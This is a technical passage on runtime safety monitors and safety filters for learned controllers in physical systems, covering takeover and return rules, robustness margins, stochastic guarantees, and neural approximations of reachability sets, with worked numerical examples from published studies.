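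A gap between the threshold for taking over and the threshold for handing control back is called hysteresis. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* applies it to ellipsoids. The safety controller takes over when the state reaches the edge of the ellipsoid and keeps control until the state is inside a smaller copy of the ellipsoid.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses both distance from the boundary and speed of approach to decide when to return control. Its rule returns control if h ≥ mη|dh/dt|, where η is the length of a time step, and if the state will also stay within its basic limits for m steps. The first condition means that h would stay non-negative for at least m steps at its present rate of change. For the braking vehicle, this rule can return control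 too early. Full braking keeps h constant, so dh/dt is zero and the first condition holds even on the boundary, although the learned controller may accelerate a moment later. Replacing |dh/dt| with the fastest possible rate of decrease in h removes the problem. At 20 m/s, one second of protection then requires a margin of about 32 metres, so the safety controller stays in command for longer.

A dwell time is the minimum period for which the safety controller must stay in control after it takes over. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems, where switching too quickly between two controllers can make the plant unstable even if each controller alone keeps it stable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a dwell time for mobile robots and also describes the average dwell time, which allows a few quick switches as long as they are rare overall.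 The monitor must also check the state, because the dwell time can end before it is safe to hand control back. For example, after one second of braking from 60 metres, the vehicle is still outside its three-second envelope.

The safety controller must also be able to satisfy the return rule. A vehicle that brakes at exactly 5 m/s² stops with the same h it had at takeover. If the monitor requires a larger h before returning control, the vehicle stays parked until the obstacle moves. The safety controller then needs a second task, bringing the plant back to a state where the learned controller can continue.

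### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues give their safety controller this second task and also try to correct the network that caused the takeover. Their main example is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, its maximum deceleration is 1.6 m/s², and 32 sensors measure the distance to obstacles. The safety controller brakes to a stop, turns the rover to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives off in that direction.

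At full speed, the monitor takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This distance consists of 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of required clearance and 0.01 metres for blind spots between the sensors. The learned controller regains control at 0.81 metres from the obstacle. The additional 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps at full speed.

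The other examples, an inverted pendulum and an insulin pump, use a prediction instead. The monitor simulates the network from the current state for ten steps and returns control if none of its commands would trigger a takeover. Because this prediction uses the network's actual behaviour, it can return control earlier than a rule that allows for any possible command. A prediction error causes another switch but does not compromise safety, because the takeover test still checks every command afterwards.

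While the safety controller drives, the network keeps running in "shadow mode", proposing commands that never reach the plant. A simulation computes where each command would have led, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the result to update the network. The network loses 20,000 points for a command that would have triggered a takeover and gains 10,000 for reaching the target.

Penalising the network's own command was important. In a separate experiment with the pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained networks for a million steps with two algorithms. In one version, the safety controller's command replaced each unrecoverable one in both the plant and the training data. The resulting networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. Networks trained with the penalty produced none. A network doesn't learn to avoid unrecoverable commands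 if their consequences are missing from its training data, which bears on how to score replaced actions behind a shield.

The rover made 10,000 trips, and the safety controller had to take over in 456 of them. The trips took 70,974 steps, and the network was updated once per step. The researchers then tested the network without a safety controller from 1,000 fixed starting points and compared it with networks that had continued their original training.

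| Network | Runs ending in an unrecoverable command | Runs out of time | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 further steps of initial training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million further steps | 108 | 78 | 814 |
| 3 million further steps | 78 | 43 | 879 |

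Retraining on 71,000 steps achieved far more than 3 million steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to where the samples come from. Ordinary training starts from random states, whereas retraining concentrates on the region near the takeover boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. The steady fall from 100 to 8 supports this explanation. However, 71,000 further steps of ordinary training gave a much worse result than no further training, which suggests that snapshots of the network vary a good deal. The paper reports only one sequence of each kind. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning that particular layout.

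The other two examples began with networks the researchers had deliberately undertrained. For the pendulum, the safety controller took over in 28 of 2,000 runs, and only one of those was in the second thousand. On its own, the network failed 976 of 1,000 tests before retraining and none afterwards.

The insulin pump regulates the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its safety controller can only switch the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The monitor therefore has to act before an overdose, while the glucose level still looks normal. Takeovers occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the network failed all 1,000 tests before retraining and none afterward. The paper reports only 61 updates for this improvement, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers that each led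 to retraining.

Finding no failures in 1,000 tests is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, so the monitor has to stay on after retraining. Its guarantee still holds because the takeover test does not depend on how the network works. Evidence about performance carries over less easily, because after 71,000 updates the network that drives the rover is no longer the one its developers tested. A monitor that predicts the network's behaviour therefore has to use the latest version.

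## Margins for disturbances, delays and wrong models

A takeover test protects a real vehicle only if its model covers what the vehicle can do. The one-period test gave a takeover distance of 43.2 metres at 20 m/s, assuming exact measurements, commands that take effect immediately and a full 5 m/s² of braking. Each assumption can fail, and each failure changes a different part of the test.

### How each error enters the test

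Because of measurement error, the monitor knows only a set X̂ of states that the sensor readings allow, not the state x itself. Latency L, the delay between a decision and its effect on the wheels, lengthens the prediction from T to T + L. The monitor then lets the learned controller continue only if

Reach_t(X̂, A) ∩ F = ∅ for every t from 0 to T + L, and Reach_{T+L}(X̂, A) ⊆ R.

Worn actuators and disturbances shrink R, because R can now include only states from which the safety controller avoids failure with the weakest actuators and under every disturbance in W. Disturbances also enlarge the reachable sets on the left side of the test. The induction behind the one-period test still holds, because passing the test covers the true state wherever it lies in X̂.

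Suppose the sensors report 20 m/s, with errors of up to 1 metre in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. Commands take 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes, on top of the 0.1 seconds between decisions, and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4.5 m/s². In the worst case, the vehicle is really travelling at 20.5 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.2 seconds. It covers 4.16 metres, reaches 21.1 m/s and then needs 21.1²/9 = 49.47 metres to stop. Adding 1 metre for the distance error, the safety controller must take over by the time the measured distance falls to 54.63 metres.

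| Error added | Takeover distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-period test) | 43.2 m | |
| Distance reading 1 m too high | 44.2 m | 1.0 m |
| Speed reading 0.5 m/s too low | 46.3 m | 2.1 m |
| Latency of 0.1 s | 49.7 m | 3.4 m |
| Braking of 4.5 instead of 5 m/s² | 54.6 m | 4.9 m |

Each error's share of the margin depends slightly on the order in which the errors are added, because their effects multiply. Weak brakes alone would add 4.6 metres, but they add 4.9 metres when the vehicle may also be moving faster than its measured speed. A monitor can avoid part of the latency margin by storing the commands in transit to the brakes and using them instead of assuming full acceleration. If both the command in transit and the next one hold the speed steady, the takeover distance falls to 51.8 metres.

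The table does not include outside disturbances. If hills and wind can change the acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, roughly the effect of a 10 per cent slope, the takeover distance rises from 54.6 to 70 metres. This allowance adds more distance than the other four combined, because the disturbance can weaken the braking throughout the stop.

Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour that the equations leave out. In the model, braking force appears in full as soon as the command arrives. If in reality it approaches its new value gradually, covering 63 per cent of the change in 0.2 seconds, the takeover distance without the slope rises from 54.6 to 61.6 metres. Treating this lag as another 0.2 seconds of latency is simple and slightly cautious, giving 61.8 metres. Treating it as a disturbance would not work, because the model is briefly wrong by 7.5 m/s² when the command changes from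 +3 to −4.5 m/s². The analysis would have to allow a disturbance of that size at all times, which would overpower the brakes.

Sensor errors can also affect the safety controller. Full braking needs no measurements, but a controller that balances a pendulum reacts to every false reading, so the designer has to include those errors when computing R.

### Robust invariant sets

A set S is robustly forward-invariant under a controller κ if x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, whatever values the disturbance takes within W. Nagumo's boundary condition then has to hold for the worst disturbance:

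∇h(x) · f(x, κ(x), w) ≥ 0 for every w ∈ W, wherever h(x) = 0.

*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) considers linear plants with an added disturbance of length at most d̄. The worst such disturbance pushes straight towards the boundary and lowers the rate of change of h by d̄‖∇h‖. A barrier filter can therefore stay robust by keeping that much in reserve:

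∇h(x) · (Ax + Bu) − d̄‖∇h(x)‖ ≥ −αh(x).

For discrete-time systems, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a set as robust control-invariant if every state x in it has at least one permitted command u that keeps the next state, Ax + Bu + w, in the set for all disturbances w ∈ W. The paper also uses an artificial disturbance to design a filter that returns the plant to the safe set after something pushes it out. Adding this recovery ability shrinks the certified set and makes the filter more restrictive.

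The margin needed for robustness grows steeply as the maximum disturbance approaches the strength of the actuators. With brakes of 5 m/s² and a disturbance of up to w̄, stopping from 20 m/s takes up to 400/(2(5 − w̄)) metres. This is 50 metres for w̄ = 1, 100 for w̄ = 3 and 200 for w̄ = 4, and at w̄ = 5 the brakes cannot guarantee a stop within any distance.

### A spacecraft that must not point at a target

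*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) presents a robust takeover monitor for a spacecraft that must keep its line of sight out of a forbidden cone. The model has five state variables, two for the pointing direction and three for the rotation rates. The thrusters supply up to 2 newton-metres of torque about one axis and 0.5 about each of the other two, and the disturbance may reach 0.02 newton-metres about each axis.

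The safety controller needs a small set in which it can hold the spacecraft indefinitely. Its gain must be high enough to resist disturbances but low enough to keep the torque it demands within the input limits, even far from the centre of the set. Abate and colleagues tried different gains and used sum-of-squares certificates to check the resulting ellipsoid against both requirements.

Ten times a second, the monitor predicts what could happen if the current command continues for 0.6 seconds and the safety controller then acts for 15 seconds. For every 0.1 seconds of this predicted period, it uses mixed monotonicity to compute a box containing all the states possible under any permitted disturbance. The command passes if no box meets the forbidden cone and the last box lies inside the ellipsoid. Computing all 156 boxes takes about one millisecond. Using angular momentum instead of rotation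 rates as variables made the boxes much tighter.

The researchers tested the monitor on a platform at Georgia Tech that floats on air bearings and turns with 12 gas thrusters. A person with a joystick tried to steer a laser beam into a ring about 18 feet away, at angles above 175 degrees. The monitor intervened when necessary, and the angle never exceeded the limit. At one takeover, the spacecraft's predicted trajectory returned to the ellipsoid within 11 seconds.

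The test shows that robust prediction is fast enough for real hardware, but not that the disturbance bound was right. The thrusters can only be on or off, so they approximate a commanded torque with pulses. During a pulse, the real torque can differ from the command by far more than 0.02 newton-metres. The pulses average out over a tenth of a second and barely move such a heavy platform, but the proof does not cover them. The commands also came from a person, not a learned controller.

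### Safe with a stated probability

Some disturbances have no credible bound. If the noise follows a normal distribution, arbitrarily large values are possible, and no bounded set is robustly invariant. The designer can then ask for the states from which the probability of failure within N steps is at most ρ. To find them, the computer replaces the yes or no of the deletion algorithm with a probability. Let V₀(x) be 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. Failure states keep the value 1, and for every other state

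V_{n+1}(x) = min over u of E[V_n(next state)],

where E is the expected value over the noise. V_N(x) is the smallest achievable probability of failure within N steps, so the stochastic safe set is {x : V_N(x) ≤ ρ}.

The time limit is essential because small risks accumulate. If each decision fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to a monitor that decides ten times a second.

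| Failure probability per decision | One minute | One hour | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.8% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.06% | 3.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0006% | 0.04% | 30% |

If the failures are not independent, Np is still an upper limit on the total.

*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) treats ρ as a limit on the risk over the whole run. The monitor multiplies together the survival probabilities of all the steps taken so far, then multiplies the result by the probability of surviving the rest of the run if the learned command acts now and the safety controller acts from then on. It accepts the command if the final product is at least 1 − ρ. For example, if ρ is 1 per cent and the steps so far carried a combined risk of 0.4 per cent, the monitor accepts a command only if the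 remaining risk is at most about 0.6 per cent.

Two simulations tested the method, each with a single state variable and a million runs. In one, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, but the unverified controller always left it off. In the other, a traffic light had to keep the density of cars on a road below 20 for 13.6 hours, but the unverified controller turned it green at every second step.

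| Result | Heating | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted failure probability | 1% | 0.05% |
| Safe runs, unverified controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| Safe runs, safety controller alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Safe runs, with the monitor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Unverified commands accepted | 19.12% | 8.5% |

The heating example used almost its whole risk budget, mostly on risk that no controller could avoid. The room started at 19.01 °C. Even at full power, the heater raises the next temperature to only 19.5 °C on average, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C pushes it below 19 °C in about 0.6 per cent of runs. Both unverified controllers were deliberately harmful, so the low acceptance rates are weak evidence about a competent learned controller.

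The guarantee covers only a single run. If the room is controlled in consecutive six-hour runs and each uses its full 1 per cent allowance for failure, the probability of at least one failure in 30 days is 70 per cent. The method also represents each plant by a finite grid of 2,000 or 20,000 states, so it is subject to the same curse of dimensionality as the deletion algorithm.

### Bounds learned from data

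A designer who does not know the disturbance has to choose between a wide bound, which reduces performance, and a narrow one, which the real disturbance may exceed. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn the bound while the plant operates. It treats the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state, such as the slope at each point of a road. Each difference between measured and predicted acceleration gives one sample of that function. If a vehicle's predicted deceleration is 5 m/s² and its measured deceleration is 4.7 m/s², the disturbance at that state is 0.3 m/s².

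A Gaussian process turns these samples into an estimate of the disturbance and a standard deviation at every state. The bound is an interval around the estimate that is wider where data are scarce. Suppose the designer first allows for a disturbance of 1 m/s², so that the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the data later give an estimate of 0.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², an interval of three standard deviations reaches up to 0.5 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 44.4 metres. Repeating the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation with the new bound then gives a new value function V.

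The interval's confidence level applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound holds in all states at once is lower. The confidence level also depends on the assumptions of the Gaussian process, such as how smoothly the disturbance varies. Data collected only on dry roads do not show how large the disturbance would be on ice.

Fisac and colleagues therefore check the bound during operation. If the disturbance now lies inside its bound by a margin s, it cannot escape for at least

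Δt = s / ((L_d + L_D)C),

where L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and its bound change from state to state, and C limits how fast the state moves. For a slope that changes by at most 0.02 m/s² per metre, a bound that changes by 0.01 per metre and a speed of 20 m/s, a margin of 0.3 lasts half a second. Stopping takes at least four seconds. A check of present conditions therefore cannot by itself justify carrying on.

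The disturbance bound need not hold everywhere. For any α ≥ 0, the smaller set {V ≥ α} is also robustly invariant, and the plant stays in it if the bound is correct on its boundary, V = α. With a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², the vehicle's value function is V = d − v²/8. Suppose the last 10 metres before the obstacle are covered in gravel that nobody has modelled. A monitor that starts braking at V = 10, which is 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, stops the vehicle before it reaches the gravel, so the error in the model does no harm.

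When observations lower the confidence in the bound to a set minimum, the monitor contracts the envelope and so intervenes earlier. It also applies the command that raises V fastest, rather than the smallest correction that keeps V from falling, to leave a margin in case the bound is slightly wrong.

In the experiment, a small quadrotor used reinforcement learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It never crashed while learning, although the safety calculation used only a simple point-mass model. A fan then introduced a disturbance the quadrotor had not met before. With the online check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and kept away from the uncertain region. Without the check, the fan could drive it into the ground, even though its safety controller was designed for disturbances. The Gaussian process and the reachability calculation both scale poorly with the number of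 variables, so the method suits small plants or larger ones that can be decomposed.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the idea to a learned world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. It perturbs the model's predictions and sets the size of the perturbations from data. The paper notes that earlier methods let the designer prescribe a physical disturbance set, such as a limit on external forces.

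### Detecting that the plant has changed

A bound derived for a healthy plant may suddenly stop holding when a part breaks. RSimplex, the architecture of Wang and colleagues, adds an uncertainty monitor to the usual envelope. The monitor continuously estimates ẋ − Ax − Bu, the part of the motion that the linear model does not predict, and smooths the estimate with a low-pass filter. The estimate does not depend on whether the commands are sensible, so a malfunctioning learned controller cannot corrupt it.

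The safety controller takes over when the estimated disturbance exceeds what the healthy plant could produce or when the state is about to leave the envelope. It then subtracts the estimated disturbance from its command. Because this cancellation is imperfect, the real trajectory can deviate from the ideal one by up to ε. The designers therefore shrink the invariant ellipsoid by ε and use the smaller set as the envelope. After a takeover, the state may leave this smaller set but stays inside the original ellipsoid.

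In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, a failure tripled the size of the disturbance, and the monitor detected it within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of cases. The monitor missed a failure that made the disturbance oscillate 150 times a second, because the filter removed the signal. The envelope rule is the backup for such cases. The safety controller takes over when the plant drifts to the boundary, and recovery takes much longer.

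The proof requires known bounds on the disturbance before and after each failure. It also assumes that sensors and actuators do not fail, which excludes worn brakes. A monitor of this type compares predicted and measured motion, so it can detect worn brakes only while the vehicle is braking. Unless the vehicle tests its brakes beforehand, the monitor may not detect the fault until an emergency.

### Wind that changes from place to place

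A drone descending between buildings may meet stronger wind even when no part has failed. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) adapts the envelope to such changes. An envelope computed for the strongest wind everywhere is safe but may keep the drone from entering the street. Measuring the current wind and assuming it stays constant is dangerous, because the drone may be unable to climb out once the wind strengthens.

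The drone's safety filter starts from the wind measured now and assumes it will grow along the flight path at the fastest rate recently observed. The drone must be able to reach a refuge, such as the open air above the buildings, before the wind could reach its maximum. If the wind now accelerates the drone at 1 m/s², and this can grow by 0.5 m/s² each second to a maximum of 4 m/s², the drone has six seconds to reach the refuge. V is computed in advance for many growth rates, so during the flight the filter only has to look up the one that matches the observed rate.

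The simulations used a drone with four state variables and ran 50 flights for each filter. "Grid" means that the usual Hamilton-Jacobi calculation produced V, and "network" means that a neural network approximated V.

| Assumption about the wind | Source of V | Flights with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as measured | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Strongest everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
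| May grow at the recent rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Stays as measured | Network | 90% | 1.19 |
| May grow at the recent rate | Network | 34% | 1.02 |

The worst-case filter was safe mainly because the drone often never left the refuge. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the violations in the last row to errors in the network's approximation of V, since many occurred outside the windy areas.

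On real Crazyflie drones with a six-variable model, the adaptive filter completed five trials without a crash, while the filter that assumed constant wind crashed in four of five. If the two filters were equally good, four crashes in ten trials would all occur with the constant-wind filter only about once in 42 times. Five trials without a crash are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate of up to 45 per cent. Because the drones are sensitive to real gusts, the researchers simulated wind by adding a disturbance to the position measurements. The trials therefore tested how the filter reacts to changing readings but did not test its performance in moving air. The method also needs an accurate model of the drone and reliable limits on the wind and its growth.

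### When the bound itself is wrong

A robust guarantee covers only disturbances in W, but a disturbance outside W does not always cause a failure. Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 4.5 m/s² that the 54.6-metre rule assumes. If every other error is at its worst, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7 m/s. If the readings are exact and the learned controller merely holds the speed constant, the vehicle travels 4 metres before braking and stops with 0.6 metres to spare, because the unused margins for other errors make up for the weak brakes. This is a good practical reason for generous margins, although they prevent a collision in this case only if the other errors happen to be small enough.

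Probabilistic guarantees are especially sensitive to wrong assumptions, because they depend on rare events. If failure requires a disturbance of five standard deviations, its probability under a normal distribution is about 3 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 20 per cent larger than assumed, the probability is more than 50 times as high. A long record of ordinary operation may not reveal the difference.

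With the methods of Fisac and colleagues, the plant stays safe despite some errors if the disturbance bound holds on the boundary of the smaller set to which the monitor retreats. The retreat has to begin while the plant is still inside that set. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 67 metres to stop if its braking deceleration drops to 3 m/s². If the drop occurs 80 metres from an obstacle and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to notice, the vehicle travels 4 metres in that time and can still stop. If it occurs at 60 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6 m/s even with instant detection.

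## Envelopes approximated by neural networks

A grid for a quadrotor with 13 state variables would need 10²⁶ points. A neural network with three layers of 512 units can estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V for any state while storing fewer than a million numbers. The memory a network needs depends mainly on how complicated V is, not on the number of variables, so researchers use networks for plants with too many state variables for a grid.

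In exchange, engineers lose the control over error that they have with a grid, which they can refine until the boundary settles. A network may be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in one region, and there is no general theorem for locating that region. If the network's estimate, written Ṽ below, is too high in a state from which failure is unavoidable, the monitor classifies that state as safe. In Tonkens and colleagues' wind simulations, replacing the grid with a network raised the share of unsafe flights from 2 to 34 per cent.

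### Training on the equation itself

Ordinary supervised training would need correct values of V, which nobody has for a large plant. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the source of supervision instead. At random states and times, the computer measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation, then adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. The loss has two parts:

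- at the final time T, the difference |Ṽ(x, T) − l(x)|;
- at all sampled times, |min{∂Ṽ/∂t + max_u min_w ∇Ṽ · f(x, u, w), l(x) − Ṽ(x, t)}|, multiplied by a weight.

The first part is necessary because a constant function that lies below l everywhere also satisfies the equation.

Suppose a network for the braking vehicle has learned Ṽ = d − v²/12, which accepts a distance of 33.3 metres at 20 m/s when the vehicle needs 40 to stop. The equation requires the value to stay constant under the best command, but under full braking Ṽ changes at the rate −v + 5v/6 = −v/6, so at 20 m/s it falls by 3.3 metres per second. The loss penalises this deviation from zero. Over the four-second stop, the deviation adds up to 40/6 = 6.7 metres, which equals the error in Ṽ at the start. Small violations can therefore accumulate into a large error along a trajectory. Because the loss is an average over random states,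 a low loss does not rule out a trajectory on which the violations all have the same sign.

The loss contains the gradient of Ṽ, and the safety controller also needs this gradient to choose its command. Common ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin use sine units instead. On their test problem, the error was about ten times as large with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units. They also train in stages, first fitting V = l at the final time and then extending the time range backwards, much as the grid method does.

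After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume in a pursuit problem with three state variables, whose solution is known almost exactly. Training on the same pursuit described with six variables took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy. Training took 20 hours for a nine-variable problem in which one vehicle pursues two others. In this problem, the network found states in which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. Separate calculations for each pair of vehicles miss these states, because an evader escaping the pursuer may run into the other evader.

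No exact solution was available for the nine-variable problem, so the network's overall accuracy on it is unknown. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make prediction errors, which make theoretical guarantees difficult. They also do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. The method's success suggests that V has a simple structure for many common robots.

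### Adding model predictive control data

Sometimes training on the equation alone fails even for small plants. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a drone that moves only vertically between a floor and a ceiling. DeepReach converged to a physically impossible solution that greatly overestimated the safe set. Their remedy is to add approximate values of V from model predictive control, which plans by simulating many possible command sequences:

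1. Pick a random state and a random starting time.
2. Simulate 100 random variations of a command sequence and record the smallest margin l along each trajectory.
3. Keep the sequence whose smallest margin is largest, and vary it again. Repeat this ten times.
4. Use the best result as a label for V at that state.

Apart from time-step errors, the labels never overstate how safe a state is, because the best sequence found can be no better than the best possible one. The network first learns from the labels alone, then from the labels and the equation together as the time range grows. Each time the range grows by 0.2 seconds, the program computes new labels, using the learned value to account for what happens after the simulation ends. A final phase penalises errors 100 times as heavily where the network classifies a state as safe but its label is unsafe.

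The comparison includes DeepReach, trained only on the equation, and a network trained only on the labels. The table gives the size of the safe set that remains after a statistical check at the 99.9 per cent level (described below in the section on sampled trajectories).

| Plant | State variables | Equation and labels | Equation only | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a thrust parameter | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |
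| Model race car | 7 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 93.7% | 71.3% | 43.0% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 97.1% | 38.2% | not tested |

In the first three rows, the percentages are shares of all the states sampled, so even a perfect method would score less than 100. The true safe set for the vertical drone covers 26.2 per cent of states. For the quadrotor, the failure set covers 3.1 per cent, which leaves at most 96.9 per cent for any safe set. The combined method therefore falls short of the quadrotor's true safe set by at most 3.2 percentage points, and DeepReach by at most 25.6. A fourth method, which trains a network directly as a control barrier function, reached 51.7 per cent for the quadrotor, but the statistical check did not apply to it.

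The last row gives shares of the true set, which is known in this case. The mean squared error of the value fell from 11.27 with DeepReach to 0.0062. The 40-variable system is simpler than its size suggests, because it consists of one "publisher" variable that influences 39 "subscribers" with identical equations. The subscribers do not influence each other, so Feng and colleagues could obtain the true solution by splitting the problem into small ones. Training took about three hours, roughly as long as for the quadrotor, while the race car took five hours. This supports their view that the computation required depends more on the difficulty of the problem than on the number of variables.

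They also used the race car's value function in a smooth blending filter, a design by Borquez and colleagues that limits how fast V may fall. An imitation-learned controller left the track in all 30 simulated runs, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision and averaged 187 metres. By the 3/n rule, 30 collision-free runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 10 per cent.

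The method is limited as a takeover monitor because it does not yet handle disturbances and its value functions cover only the next 1 to 1.2 seconds. Feng and colleagues say that such safety values typically stop changing within a short horizon. Where the values are still changing at the end of the horizon, the safe set includes states from which the system cannot avoid failure shortly afterward, as happens when the deletion algorithm stops too early.

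### The discounted safety backup

Training on the equation requires a formula for the plant's dynamics. Reinforcement learning can estimate V from recorded or simulated steps alone. In discrete time, with f(x, u) as the next state and no disturbance, V satisfies

V(x) = min{l(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}.

The worst margin from now on is the present margin or the worst margin after the best next command, whichever is worse. A learning algorithm repeatedly replaces its estimate of the worst margin with the value this rule gives. Engineers call this update a backup.

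This converges reliably if the backup is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the safety backup is not one. If the estimate starts at −100 everywhere and every margin is above −100, the right-hand side is also −100 everywhere, so the estimate never improves. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and others therefore added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

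V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If it ends now, with probability 1 − γ, only the present margin l(x) counts. Otherwise the original backup applies, which takes the maximum over commands to find the best future, then the minimum of that future and the present margin. The new backup is a contraction with a single solution, which approaches the true V as γ approaches 1.

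For γ below 1, however, the discount enlarges the set, and on the dangerous side. The present margin is never lower than the minimum, so mixing it in can only raise the value. The discounted set {V ≥ 0} therefore contains the whole viability kernel and may also contain doomed states. For the vehicle braking fully from 20 m/s, with ten steps per second, the exact solution of the discounted equation gives these boundaries:

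| Discount factor γ | Distance accepted at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.8 m |
| 0.99 | 35.0 m |
| 0.999 | 39.5 m |
| 1 (true value) | 40 m |

With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts ten seconds on average. That is more than twice the time a vehicle needs to stop from 20 m/s, but the boundary at that speed is still 5 metres too close to the obstacle. A vehicle that starts braking there hits the obstacle at 7 m/s. A higher threshold can compensate, but the correction needed varies from state to state, and at 10 m/s it is only 0.7 metres.

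Designers usually raise γ towards 1 during training, which improves accuracy but weakens the contraction that keeps training stable. Chen and colleagues separate the two effects. Their method follows a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps, takes the worst margin seen, and only sometimes includes the network's estimate for later steps. One parameter sets how far the method looks ahead (100 steps on average in their main setting), and another keeps the backup a contraction. They report better boundaries and margins than with the discounted backup, both in simulation and on real humanoid robots. When the method leaves out the estimate, it ignores dangers beyond the steps it followed, so this version is also optimistic unless the look-ahead is very long. The method evaluates one given controller, so its target is a recoverable set, not the viability kernel.

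A different discount avoids the shift in principle. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) starts from a value function that multiplies the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ. This shrinks a future margin but never changes its sign, so a collision still gives a negative value. But collisions far in the future give values very close to zero. With γ = 0.9, a margin of −1 metre 50 steps ahead counts as −5 millimetres, and a tiny network error can flip its sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also aims for a contraction that preserves the meaning of the reachable set.

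Reinforcement learning has extended reachability to much larger plants than grids can handle. Ganai and colleagues list published results with 18 state variables for the 2019 method and up to 112 for a later one that uses laser range readings. None of the model-free methods in their table accounts for a worst-case disturbance. Most assume deterministic dynamics, and the others use random disturbances or unfamiliar environments. The results for larger plants therefore rely on a weaker notion of safety, even if the network has no error.

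### Checking the set with sampled trajectories

A learned value function comes with a safety controller, which applies the command that Ṽ rates best. That makes it possible to test the set by simulation. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose a threshold δ and take the states with Ṽ above δ as the candidate safe set.
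2. Draw N independent random states from it.
3. Simulate the safety controller from each one and count the number k that end in failure.
4. Choose a small probability β of being misled by an unlucky sample, and find the smallest ε for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the candidate set is unsafe. If ε is too large, one can raise δ, which shrinks the set, and repeat the procedure.

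The sum is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. If no simulation fails, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. For N = 3,000 and β = 0.05, this gives ε = 0.0998 per cent, so after 3,000 independent samples without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 0.1 per cent. The bound would rise to 0.16 per cent with one failure and to 0.26 per cent with three.

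A designer who tries many thresholds at 95 per cent confidence may find one that passes by luck. Lin and Bansal avoid this by setting β to 10⁻¹⁶, which keeps the total risk negligible even after a million attempts. If no samples fail, this setting requires only about 12 times as many samples as 95 per cent confidence does.

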